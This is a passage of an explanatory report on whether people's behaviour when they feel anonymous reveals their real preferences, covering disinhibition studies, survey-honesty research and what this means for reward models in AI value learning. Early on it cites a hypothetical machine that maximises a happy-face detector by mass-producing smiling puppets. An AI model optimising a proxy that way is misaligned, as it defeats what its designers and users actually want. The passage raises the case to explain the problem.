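# Whether People's Behavior When They Feel Anonymous Shows Their Real Preferences, and What AI Systems Should Learn from It

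## The question and the terms it needs

People often behave differently when they believe that nobody can identify them. They type questions into a search box that they would not ask a friend, and they post comments they would not sign. Philosophers have long asked whether such behavior shows what people really want, and psychologists and economists have since tested parts of the question. It now matters to engineers too, because recommendation feeds and chatbots learn what people want partly from clicks, chats and ratings. People produce much of this data alone, believing that it will not be traced to them.

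Two invented cases show why the question is hard.

A man watches videos of strangers being publicly humiliated, but only when he is alone. He would never put one on with friends in the room, and he has used the feed's controls to ask for fewer of them. When one turns up anyway, he watches it to the end.

A woman in a strict religious community privately reads long accounts by people who left the faith. She publicly denies having any doubts because she could lose her family if she admitted to them.

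This report calls them the viewer and the doubter. Both do something unobserved that they would hide from others, and their click logs would look much the same. Most people would still judge that the viewer disowns what he does in private, while the doubter means what she does. That judgment could be wrong, because the viewer may have asked for fewer videos only to feel respectable, and the doubter may be reading out of curiosity about a life she does not want.

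### Value learning and reward models

Value learning means getting an AI system to infer what people want or value from their behavior, statements or feedback, so that it can act on what it infers. Writing the goal down instead tends to go badly, as Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* using a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard proposed training a recognizer for happy faces and voices, then building a machine that acts to produce as many of them as possible. A powerful machine with that goal would do best by mass-producing puppets that smile. Soares compares specifying what people value to recognizing cats in video. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats, but engineers can train a recognizer on labeled examples, and perhaps they can do the same for values.

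The labels have to come from people, and mostly come from what they do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the assumption that behavior shows what people value to economics, and criticizes AI researchers for largely adopting it without considering alternatives. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) adds that people care about far more than they can ever show through their actions, so a learner always has to extrapolate from a small sample.

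The usual tool is a reward model, which developers train on human choices or ratings to score outputs, and then use to train another system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method could work for complex tasks. One task was to make a simulated robot do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula but easy to recognize. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. One neural network learned to predict their choices, while another learned to move in ways that the first scored highly. Training the backflip took about an hour of human time.

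Chatbot developers do much the same with text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's own answers, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that if this last step optimizes strongly for the score, even a small gap in score can change the chatbot's answers a lot, so a minor error in the reward model can become a major one in the chatbot. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the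 chatbot to the comparisons directly.

### The choice formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need a model of how people choose. The standard one, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score r and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises toward one as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

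Suppose the viewer, while alone, chooses between a humiliation clip (A) and a cooking clip (B) 100 times, and picks the humiliation clip 73 times. The formula fits best when r(A) − r(B) is about 1, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as 101 and 100, since comparisons fix only the difference. If he picks the humiliation clip only 5 times in 100 when his friends are beside him, the best-fitting difference becomes about −2.9. The man and the clips are the same, but the formula has no term for who else is in the room. A developer who wants a single score for the clip has to trust one set of choices over the other, or blend them.

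The formula assumes that people are what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls noisily rational. On this assumption, each option has a definite worth to the person, who usually picks the better one but makes random mistakes, less often when the difference in worth is larger. Developers can adjust the amount of noise. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people's attention lapses even when the right answer is obvious.

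Real people depart from this picture in several ways. They sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Different people also want different things, but the usual training procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. This is Halpern and colleagues' main objection. Instructions, time pressure and cultural expectations also affect raters' judgments, and the textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites these influences when it warns against treating raters' labels as ground truth.

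For private behavior, the assumption about mistakes matters most. Random slips average out with enough data, but shame, fear and compulsion do not, because each pushes choices steadily in one direction. If the viewer watches because of a compulsion he dislikes, another thousand clicks will only raise the probability the reward model assigns to his liking what he sees.

### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

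So far, this report has used "preference" in several senses. A **revealed preference** is one an observer infers from a person's choices. The term comes from economics, and feeds rely on the idea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many feeds are designed on the assumption that what a person is most likely to engage with is what they find most rewarding.

The inference depends on describing the choice correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in the basket and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. On a crude reading, she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. The contradiction disappears once the observer sees that she was declining to take the last piece of fruit at somebody else's table. Her choice was partly about manners, which a record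 showing only that she refused an available apple would leave out.

A **stated preference** is one that a person reports when asked. It can capture wishes that people never get to act on, but people may distort their answers, and the wording of a question can affect them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had listed with the stories they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was on their list. Shuffling the lists among readers still produced a match for about 62%, so the lists were informative, but only modestly better than chance. They overlapped much less with the full range of categories people read, averaging 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no categories in common) to 1 (identical sets).

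Some gaps between what people say and what they do are more troubling than an incomplete list. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers chose them because they showed this gap, so the study can't show how common it is in general. The gap alone also doesn't show whether to believe people's words or their behavior, because someone trying to look good would also say they wanted reliable news.

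An **endorsed preference** is one that a person, on reflection, wants to have and to be guided by. Its opposite is a **disowned impulse**, a desire that moves a person to act but that they reject on reflection. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them. Philosophers sometimes idealize the reflection and ask what someone would want if they were calm, fully informed and free of reasoning errors, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to find out.

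*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks viewers what they want to see. The paper's example is Alice, who keeps watching video-game clips but wants to see fewer. The extension prompts her to say so while she scrolls, then removes matching clips and simulates viewing habits that would steer the feed elsewhere. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, 49% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20% in a group that had to take the initiative. The prompted group also spent 59% of their watch time on such videos, compared with 21% in the other group. The trial was small, but people watched more of what they wanted when the feed offered more of it, which suggests that much of what looks like preference reflects what is available.

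Both what people say and what they do are evidence about what they endorse, and either can mislead. The viewer's stated preferences are the endorsed ones, and the clicks are impulses. But the doubter says in public what her community requires, and her endorsed preference, if she has settled on one, shows only in what she reads. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, makes the general point that people's surroundings can constrain them into acting against their values.

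### Four ways of being unobserved

"Anonymous" is just as loose a word. It runs together four conditions that often come apart.

- **Being unnamed**: nobody can attach the act to an identity. A man shouting in a stadium crowd is unnamed, though thousands hear him.
- **Being unseen**: nobody observes the act as it happens. The viewer on his sofa is unseen, but if he is logged in, the company has his name beside every clip.
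- **Being free of consequences**: nobody can or will reward or punish the act. An heir whose money is beyond anyone's reach can insult his dinner guests by name and in full view. The doubter is in the reverse position, since nobody sees her read, yet a browser history left open could ruin her.
- **Merely believing any of these**: the person takes the condition to hold, whether or not it does.

Perceived anonymity is a person's belief that nobody can trace an act to them. This belief guides what they do even when it is wrong, though the consequences depend on whether the act can in fact be traced. A person can feel completely anonymous while a server records every second of viewing. They can also feel watched when nobody is watching, as when the doubter avoids a website because she imagines that an elder checks the router. An audience is anyone the person believes may see the act and judge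 them for it. The people who might read a server log therefore become an audience only when the user starts to think about them.

The conditions also affect different motives. Posting under a false name reduces accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify what one says or does. But the person posting may still badly want the other posters' approval, so image concern, how much people care what an act will lead others to think of them, can remain. Anonymity may also bring disinhibition, a loosening of the restraints that normally keep people from saying or doing something. An experiment that hides people's names therefore tests something different from one that hides what they do.

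### The ring of Gyges

The oldest well-known statement of the question is in Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon, pressing Socrates to defend justice, tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. Gyges takes a gold ring from a corpse he finds in a chasm opened by an earthquake, and later discovers by accident that turning its setting toward his palm makes him invisible. He then gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

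Glaucon uses the story to argue for a view he attributes to others, that people are just only because they have to be. On this view, doing wrong is naturally good, but the harm of suffering wrong outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who can't be sure of doing wrong without suffering it therefore compromise by agreeing not to wrong one another, and that agreement is justice. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had a ring, both would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they pleased. He takes this as proof that the just man was never just willingly. He adds that observers would think anyone who had the ring and left other people's goods alone was a wretched fool, but would praise him in front of one another for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

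Glaucon's argument has two steps. He predicts, without evidence, that people with the ring would do wrong, and then infers that what they do with it shows what they wanted all along. A reader could accept the prediction and still reply that such power tempts or corrupts people, so that the ring changes what they want. The ring also grants all the conditions of anonymity at once. Gyges is unseen, so nobody can name or punish him, and he knows this because he has tested the ring. But Glaucon says that a man is unjust wherever he "thinks that he can safely be unjust," which requires only that the man believe he is safe.

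Glaucon then proposes the reverse test. He imagines a perfectly just man with a lifelong reputation for injustice, who gets none of the honors that justice usually brings. If the man stays just, he must want justice for itself. This test keeps the audience and removes only its approval. It would be a fairer test for the doubter, whose neighbors would condemn her for saying openly what she reads about in private.

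On one view, people show their real preferences when they believe nobody can identify them, because they no longer have any reason to look good. On the rival view, their anonymous behavior shows impulses they disown, careless responses, or the habits of an anonymous crowd.

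## What anonymity changes in people, and whether it uncovers a true self

Both views rest on an assumption about what anonymity does to a person. If it only removes a restraint, anonymous behavior shows inclinations people already had. If it also changes their frame of mind or leads them to copy those around them, their behavior is evidence about the situation as well as about them. Or anonymity may change hardly anyone and simply attract certain people to the places that offer it.

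### Suler's six factors

The usual starting point is *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004), a short theoretical article. It lists six features of online life that weaken people's inhibitions, usually in combination.

Suler calls one of these factors dissociative anonymity. Someone who posts under an invented username can keep what they do there apart from the rest of their life, so they don't have to take responsibility for it. A man who insults strangers under such a name may tell himself afterward that it wasn't really him. Invisibility is a separate factor, because people can know who they are writing to and still not see each other. A woman who tells her brother by email that she is leaving her husband does not have to watch his face. Suler compares this to the psychoanalyst sitting behind the patient so that the analyst's visible reactions don't affect what the patient says.

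Asynchronicity means that replies come late or not at all. In conversation, other people's reactions keep steering a speaker back toward what is acceptable. Someone who posts a furious message and logs off doesn't see those reactions. Suler calls this an "emotional hit and run," a phrase he borrows from the psychotherapist Kali Munro.

Two of the factors involve imagination. In what Suler calls solipsistic introjection, readers give an online companion a voice and perhaps a face, based partly on their own wishes and past relationships. After weeks of messages, a man may feel that he is talking to someone in his own head, where it is safe to confess. In dissociative imagination, people treat the online world as a game whose rules stop applying when they switch off the computer. A player who spends the evening humiliating other players' characters can think of it as only part of the game.

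The remaining factor is the minimization of status and authority. Titles, suits and large offices have little influence in a text forum, so a student who would never interrupt a professor in a lecture may flatly contradict the same professor there.

Only dissociative anonymity is about being unnamed. Several of the other factors could affect two people who know each other well, and most require a conversation partner. The viewer is watching clips and the doubter is reading, so neither has one. Invisibility fits them best, because Suler extends it to people who visit websites without anyone knowing they are there.

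Suler calls disinhibition benign when people share secret fears and wishes or go out of their way to help a stranger, and toxic when they insult or threaten others or visit pornographic, criminal or violent parts of the internet that they would never explore in person. He thinks the benign form is sometimes an attempt to understand oneself better, while the toxic form may be venting that achieves nothing. He grants that many cases are hard to classify. Someone may confide too much in a new friend and then feel ashamed, while a hostile outburst in a chat room could be a breakthrough for a person who never gets angry.

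Wen and Miura (2025), in *Online disinhibition is not a master key*, object that this division is circular. Researchers can tell which kind of disinhibition someone had only from whether the person behaved well or badly, so they can't then cite it as the cause of that behavior.

### Suler's case against a hidden true self

Some people report feeling more like their true selves online, and Suler understands why others are tempted to believe them. When a man vents bottled-up anger in a forum, or a shy woman writes affectionately to someone she met online, they seem to reveal real feelings they usually hide. Suler traces this idea to Freud, who pictured the mind as something like an archaeological site, with manners and defenses in the upper layers and the true self underneath. On this view, stripping away any layer brings us closer to the true self.

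Suler replies that people more readily accept a trait as "true" if they regard it as positive and productive, a tendency that psychologists have since studied in experiments. So they will sooner attribute the woman's warmth to her true self than the man's rage to his. But Suler, following Freud, holds that selfish and aggressive urges are also basic to personality, as are the defenses people build to control them. Calling one of these the true self is therefore a value judgment.

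Suler then asks who or what does the inhibiting. If the man keeps his temper at work, the part of him that restrains it is as real as the temper. The roles he plays at work and at home are stable and he needs them to function, though they may look superficial. Suler supports this with an observation from therapy. Even when treatment weakens a patient's defenses, remnants survive and remain useful, and some develop into strengths unrelated to the original conflict.

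Finally, Suler argues that a person always acts in some setting. If a man is calm face to face and aggressive online, Suler sees no reason to think that either setting shows the real man. Instead of layers, he proposes "constellations," clusters of emotion, memory and thought that particular settings bring out. Guilt and anxiety may belong to the cluster that is active in person and be missing from the one that is active online. He doubts that anyone has a single online self, since email, a game and a forum may each bring out a slightly different cluster.

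Suler still held this position in *The Online Disinhibition Effect, 20 Years Later* (2016). He recalls that lawyers asked him several times to help defend men who had made sexual advances online to a police officer posing as an underage girl. They wanted him to testify that disinhibition had overpowered their clients. He refused because he thinks people are as responsible for what they do online as for what they do anywhere else. He also concedes that very few experiments demonstrate the effect, that it hardly affects some people, and that people who distrust the internet may be more inhibited there.

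His argument is a good one against the idea that the self has layers, but two parts of a person can be equally real without the person endorsing both. The viewer's enjoyment and his embarrassment are both his own, and he has asked the feed to act on the embarrassment.

The argument also treats all restraints alike. The doubter keeps quiet because her family might cut her off. The fear is hers, but it is a response to a threat and would probably fade if the threat did. The angry man may keep his temper because he believes it is wrong to shout at people. Anonymity removes her reason for silence but not his reason for restraint, even if he temporarily forgets it. Suler's theory does not distinguish these cases, but anyone trying to learn what people want needs to.

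### Traits that people wish they could show

A rival line of work keeps the phrase "true self" but narrows its meaning. *Can You See the Real Me?* (Bargh, McKenna and Fitzsimons, 2002) adapted the phrase from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. In the experiments, a person's true self is the set of traits they believe they have and would like to express, but usually can't. A quiet student who thinks she is funny would list humor under her true self. The actual self is the set of traits a person has and does express.

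In their first experiment, 46 students at New York University wrote both lists. Each then met another student, either in an internet chat room or across a table, for 5 or 15 minutes. Afterward, a computer showed them the words from their own lists mixed with 35 others, and they pressed a key as quickly as they could to show whether each word described them. A quick answer suggests that an idea already came readily to mind. Students who had chatted online responded faster to their true-self traits, and slower to their actual-self traits, than those who had met in person. The length of the conversation made no difference.

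In a second experiment, with 36 students, merely expecting an online conversation did not have the same effect, so something about the conversation itself seems to have mattered.

The third experiment tested whether the other person noticed. Forty students talked in mixed-sex pairs, online or face to face, and then listed the traits they thought their partner had. Judges counted how many of these matched the partner's own lists. Students who met online conveyed more of their true-self traits than students who met in person. Both groups conveyed their actual-self traits about equally well. Students who met online also liked each other more, with an average rating of 5.55 against 3.05 on a scale from −7 to +7.

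These studies are small, and the chat room hid faces and voices as well as names, so they can't show that anonymity was responsible. Some of the matches in the third experiment may also reflect the partner's wishful thinking. Online, the more students liked their partner, the more they credited that partner with the qualities of their ideal close friend (a correlation of 0.51, compared with about zero for those who met in person). This could produce matches if people long to show the same traits that others hope to find in a friend.

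Even taken at face value, the results are about traits that people would like others to see. They support the idea that distance from one's usual circle can help people express something they endorse, and most observers would see the doubter's private reading that way. The viewer probably wouldn't list a taste for other people's humiliation among the qualities he wishes he could show. Bargh and colleagues allow a true self to include unflattering traits, such as being bratty or aggressive, but only if the person would like to express them. Their findings therefore don't support the broader claim that everything people do anonymously shows what they are really like.

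### Separating anonymity from everything else online

A chat room differs from a conversation at a table in many ways at once. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, tried to separate the effects of three of these differences. Their 142 participants, all students at two Israeli institutions, took part under eight conditions that covered every combination of anonymity, invisibility and lack of eye contact. Visibility and eye contact can be varied separately because a webcam may show a person's face without the two people meeting each other's eyes. The researchers measured "flaming," which includes insults, threats, swearing and other hostile language.

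Lapidot-Lefler and Barak expected anonymity to have the strongest effect, but neither anonymity nor invisibility had a significant effect on its own. Lack of eye contact did, and anonymity made a difference only in combination with it. They concluded that researchers had paid too much attention to namelessness, and suggested that people respond to a broader sense of being unidentifiable, which depends partly on whether somebody is looking at them.

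The experiment split 142 people across eight conditions, with only about 18 in each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of anonymity. The earlier results that the two researchers review are also mixed. In a 2001 experiment by Douglas and McGarty, people flamed more when their names or addresses were disclosed.

The findings are similar for the benign side of disinhibition. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 14 studies, anonymity had an average correlation of 0.184 with how much people disclosed about themselves online, so it accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in disclosure (0.184 squared). Results varied widely between studies, and neither the type of anonymity, the measure of disclosure, nor the task explained the differences. An engineer therefore could not use this average to work out how much more people reveal on a particular anonymous site.

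Wen and Miura suspected that researchers were overlooking motive. On their account, disinhibition helps people act on existing desires but doesn't create new ones. They tested this using "likes." In their first study, 345 Japanese internet users read an invented thread about a government plan to cull cows and a controversy over edible crickets. Half of the 18 replies were inflammatory and half ordinary. The researchers drew the content from real discussions on an anonymous forum. A questionnaire measured how uninhibited each person felt online.

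Wen and Miura predicted that feeling uninhibited would matter more for likes on the inflammatory replies, but it didn't. They then went back to the participants and asked how annoying and how sensational they had found each reply, and 320 answered. With these ratings, the prediction held. Uninhibited people were more willing than others to like replies they themselves found annoying or sensational, while the trait made little difference for bland replies. This result is weaker evidence than a successful first prediction would have been, because the researchers turned to this measure only after the original one had failed.

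The second study used a single post that attacked the government in extreme language. Across all 425 participants, people who felt less inhibited were slightly more likely to click "like", with a correlation of 0.13. But people's opinions of the post, which the researchers had asked for before showing the "like" button, predicted their clicks far better than how uninhibited they felt. Of the 279 people who viewed the post unfavorably, only one clicked. Among the 146 who viewed it favorably, disinhibition made no significant difference, although Wen and Miura had expected it to matter most in this group.

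This is some of the best evidence that anonymous acts express something the person already thinks, because people who disapproved almost never clicked. But the participants had just recorded their opinions, which may have nudged them to act consistently. All of them were also anonymous, so the study compared more and less inhibited people and can't show what anonymity would change in any one of them.

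### Whether the same people are hostile offline

If anonymity turned ordinary people into trolls, we would expect many people who are polite in person to be hostile online. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, looked for such people in eight studies with 8,434 participants from the United States and Denmark. People in both countries did see online political discussions as more hostile than offline ones. On a hostility scale from 0 to 1, Americans rated online discussions at 0.57 and offline ones at 0.38, while Danes rated them at 0.65 and 0.34.

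When the researchers asked about people's own conduct, the difference disappeared. In one of the studies, 770 Americans who at least occasionally followed or took part in political discussions reported how often they had done various things, from making fun of opponents to threatening or harassing them. The average was 0.17 both online and offline, and the correlation between people's online and offline scores was 0.84. The equal averages rule out the possibility that everyone became nastier online by the same amount, which a high correlation alone would not.

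The hostile people also scored high on status-driven risk taking, a willingness to run great risks for money or standing. This trait predicted hostility equally well online and offline. Bor and Petersen conclude that the internet mainly makes hostile people more visible. An online rant may reach thousands of people. In line with their conclusion, participants reported seeing more attacks online than offline, and the difference was much larger for attacks on strangers than for attacks on themselves or their friends.

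*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 30 countries and 15,202 participants. In every country, people who were hostile online were hostile offline too, and they scored higher on status seeking.

These findings all rely on self-reports. Bor and Petersen note that lying would distort the comparison only if people lied more about one setting than the other, and they found little sign of that. Participants judged hostile messages only very slightly less inappropriate online than offline. People who admitted to more hostility also wrote somewhat more hostile comments when asked to respond to a Facebook post. Dolan (2026) reports in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility* that the researchers behind the 30-country survey used a virtual dice game with American participants to test for social desirability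 bias, and the results suggested that people were answering honestly.

These checks are reassuring about the online half of the comparison, but nobody watched the participants argue at home or at work, and Bor and Petersen call for data on actual offline behavior. Some people may think of themselves as blunt and give much the same answers about both settings, which would raise the correlation.

Being online is also not the same as being anonymous. Bor and Petersen compared online and offline interaction as a whole, so they didn't isolate the effect of anonymity. They note that the speed of online exchanges might increase hostility while their public nature reduces it. Anonymity could likewise have an effect that something else cancels out. They cite a 2015 study by Ian Rowe in which anonymous forums were more hostile than forums where people could be identified, though that could also mean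 that hostile people prefer anonymous forums. Bor and Petersen's results therefore count against the popular idea that going online brings out the worst in everyone, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a person moves from a named account to an unnamed one.

### Crowds, costumes and comment sections

Long before the internet, psychologists studied deindividuation, the loss of the sense of being a separate individual, which they thought happened in crowds and behind masks. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak recount an experiment that Philip Zimbardo published in 1969. Participants had to give electric shocks to other people. Some wore hoods and loose smocks, while others wore their own clothes and a name tag. Those in hoods gave longer shocks. The classic interpretation was that anonymity had weakened their self-control and let aggression out.

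In a 1998 meta-analysis of deindividuation studies, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears concluded instead that anonymous people tend to follow the norms of the group they are in. People who no longer stand out as individuals still care about what is appropriate, but they rely on the group to judge it. Anonymity makes people more violent in a violent group, but it can also make them gentler in a group that expects gentleness.

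Johnson and Downing's experiment, published in 1979, fits this account. They used costumes to vary the cues while keeping people anonymous. According to Wen and Miura's summary, anonymous participants were less aggressive in nurses' uniforms and more aggressive in Ku Klux Klan outfits, while anonymity by itself did not predict aggression. Zimbardo's hoods may therefore have suggested to their wearers how they ought to behave, as well as hiding their faces.

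Comment sections supply similar cues. For *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues recruited 667 people through an online job site and gave them a five-minute quiz. Half got easy questions, such as unscrambling "PAPHY," and averaged 11.2 out of 15. The others got hard ones, such as "DEANYON," averaged 1.9, and then learned that the typical score was 8. This reliably put them in a worse mood. Everyone then had to comment on an article about the 2016 Democratic primary under a random username. Some saw three civil comments at the top of the page, and others saw three abusive ones.

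Two raters who did not know which group a comment came from decided whether it counted as trolling. Among people who had taken an easy quiz and seen civil comments, 35% of posts were trolling. A bad mood or abusive comments alone raised the figure to just under half, and the two together raised it to 68%. The definition of trolling included sarcasm and irrelevant remarks as well as insults, so the 35% figure doesn't mean that a third of calm people are abusive. But the rate nearly doubled even though everyone was equally anonymous.

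The same researchers analyzed about 16.5 million comments from CNN's website. About a quarter of the posts that users flagged as abusive came from people who had no flagged posts in earlier discussions. When a newcomer wrote the fifth post in an exchange, it was flagged 2% of the time if none of the first four posts had been flagged, 7% if one had, and 49% if all four had. Some articles attract more abuse than others, which could explain part of this, but the pattern was weaker and still appeared when the researchers compared exchanges under the same article.

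They also tried to predict which posts on this site would get flags. They scored each prediction method by how well it ranked flagged posts above unflagged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the posts just before a given post scored 0.74, higher than the 0.66 from using the writer's identity.

That seems to conflict with Bor and Petersen, who found that the same people are hostile in different settings. Part of the explanation is that Cheng and colleagues wanted to study ordinary people, so they left out users whom the site had banned and users whose every post it had deleted. As Bor and Petersen point out, this removes many of the most persistently hostile people. The two teams also asked different questions. A person's average hostility can be the same online and off, even though when they lose their temper depends on their mood and on what others have just said.

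### Which explanations survive

The claim that anonymity by itself puts people into a different state has the weakest support. Bargh and colleagues found that different traits came to mind after an online chat, and Cheng and colleagues showed that a passing mood can change what people write. But the chat experiments did not separate anonymity from other features of the chat, and in the trolling experiment a quiz, rather than anonymity, caused the bad mood. Suler's constellations remain a plausible way to describe how people vary between settings, but they are hard to test because almost any difference in behavior would fit.

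The view that anonymity releases existing motives fits the evidence better, as long as those motives need not be deep. People rarely like an extreme post they disagree with, and few who are peaceful in person report attacking others online. So an anonymous act usually reflects something in the person, which might be a conviction they have held for years or irritation at a word puzzle they failed ten minutes ago. Cheng and colleagues suggest that many of their participants disliked the article from the start but would normally have put it more politely, and that the abusive comments made bluntness seem acceptable. If so, the participants' annoyance was their own, but the group partly shaped how they expressed it.

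There is good evidence that anonymous people conform to local norms in groups, such as a forum or a comment section. This explains less about the viewer and the doubter, who act alone. Even they may pick up some sense of what is normal, the viewer from a clip's view count and the doubter from other readers who say they had the same doubts.

Self-selection can make online discussion more hostile without anyone becoming more hostile. In Bor and Petersen's studies, status-driven people talked about politics more than others, both online and offline. In two of the studies, people with little status drive also discussed politics less online than in person, though a third study did not find this. A small difference in who posts can have a large effect on what readers see. Suppose a forum has 100 members, of whom five are hostile and write 20 comments each, 50 are civil and write one each, and 45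 only read. Two-thirds of the comments are then hostile, although 95 of the members wrote none of them. The comments would be a very misleading sample of what the members think, even if every comment were sincere.

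## Whether anonymous answers are more truthful

Much of the evidence on online hostility came from questionnaires, which are only useful if people tell the truth. Researchers who ask about drug use, cheating or prejudice usually promise anonymity to encourage honesty. They can sometimes check the answers against what people did, to test directly whether people are more truthful when they are anonymous.

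Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, leads people to say they voted when they didn't, or to deny that they failed a course. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, point out that people also give false answers because they fear a fine, prison or violence. They argue that a question's sensitivity distorts an answer only if the person has in mind someone who might learn or guess it, thinks that someone prefers a particular answer, and expects bad consequences for giving a different one.

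The doubter would have good reason to lie on a survey if she suspected that an elder might read it. Taking her name off the form would help, provided she trusted that nobody could trace it to her. But Blair and colleagues add that the person whose disapproval a respondent wants to avoid can be the respondent. If the viewer likes to think of himself as kind, he has a reason to deny enjoying the humiliation clips even on an untraceable form.

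### The assumption that more admissions mean more honesty

When people admit to more bad behavior on an anonymous form than on a signed one, researchers have often concluded that the anonymous answers are more honest. Survey methodologists call this the "more-is-better" assumption. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, explain that it works only if people sometimes falsely deny a behavior but never falsely admit to it. It also requires everyone to agree on which answer is embarrassing, but some people might hide their cannabis use while others exaggerate it.

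Suppose that 20 students out of 100 have shoplifted. When a researcher asks them by name, 12 of the 20 admit it and nobody else does. The estimate is 12%, and eight students' answers are false. When the researcher asks anonymously, 14 of the 20 admit it, but six of the other 80 also tick "yes" because they are rushing or have misread the question. The estimate is now 20%, which is correct, but 12 students' answers are false.

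The anonymous survey is the better choice for estimating how common shoplifting is, but the named survey is better for learning what each student did. A recommendation feed meant to serve each user individually falls into the second case. For either purpose, judging which survey is better requires knowing the truth about each student, not just the totals.

### Candor and care

In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) argue that anonymity gives people less reason to make themselves look good when they answer questions, which should make them more candid. But it also makes them less accountable, so they have less reason to think carefully.

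In three studies of college students, anonymity sometimes led the students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. A researcher who counted only admissions could have mistaken those less accurate reports for more honest ones.

Anonymity also increased satisficing, survey researchers' term for giving a good-enough answer without working out the right one. This suggests that at least some of the errors came from a lack of effort.

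All the participants were college students, and the balance between candor and care may differ for people with more at stake. Someone like the doubter has much to gain from the protection of anonymity, and she might also answer questions about her faith carefully because the subject matters to her.

Other researchers have found that privacy does improve accuracy. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau asked recent university graduates about their academic records, including embarrassing details such as poor grades. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire, then checked the answers against the university's files. Graduates who answered on the web admitted more and were more accurate than those who spoke to an interviewer, and the automated system fell in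 between. Misreporting remained high even without an interviewer.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Graduates who answered Kreuter and colleagues' survey on the web didn't have to admit a bad grade to another person, but they were still identifiable, since the researchers could match each answer to a graduate's file. Lelkes and colleagues removed the names. The comparison is loose because the questions and samples also differed, but it suggests that people who are unobserved but identifiable can answer more candidly without taking less care.

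### List experiments

Researchers have also devised ways to ask questions without learning any one person's answer. In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey that the political scientist Eric Kramon used to study vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election.

Interviewers read a randomly chosen group four statements about the campaign:

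- Politicians put up posters or signs in your area.
- You read the newspaper almost every day to learn about the campaign.
- You met a politician personally to discuss his or her candidacy.
- You discussed the campaign with a chief or another traditional leader.

Another group heard the same statements and one more, that they had received money from a party or politician.

According to the published counts, the 622 people who heard the short list reported an average of 1.73 true statements, and the 653 who heard the longer list reported 1.93. Because the lists were assigned at random, the additional statement should account for the difference of 0.20, so an estimated 20% of voters received money. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who answered "two" received money, but anyone who answered "five" revealed that they did.

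For a third group, the extra statement was that they had voted for a party or politician because of money they were given. The same subtraction gives about 23%. This is higher than the estimate for receiving money, which can't be right, but each estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, easily enough to explain the difference. When interviewers asked directly, the share who admitted receiving money roughly matched the list estimate, but clearly fewer people admitted that it had influenced their vote than the list estimate implied, so Kenyans seem to have found it easier to admit taking money than being influenced by it.

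Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, tested whether ordinary anonymity is enough to get truthful answers. Their 2,516 participants answered on their own computers and never gave their names. Half answered sensitive questions directly. The others saw each sensitive item in a list and reported only how many items on the list were true of them. When asked directly, 11.3% said they did not consider themselves heterosexual, compared with an estimated 18.6% using lists. The share who had had a same-sex sexual experience was 17.2% when asked directly and an estimated 27.4% using lists.

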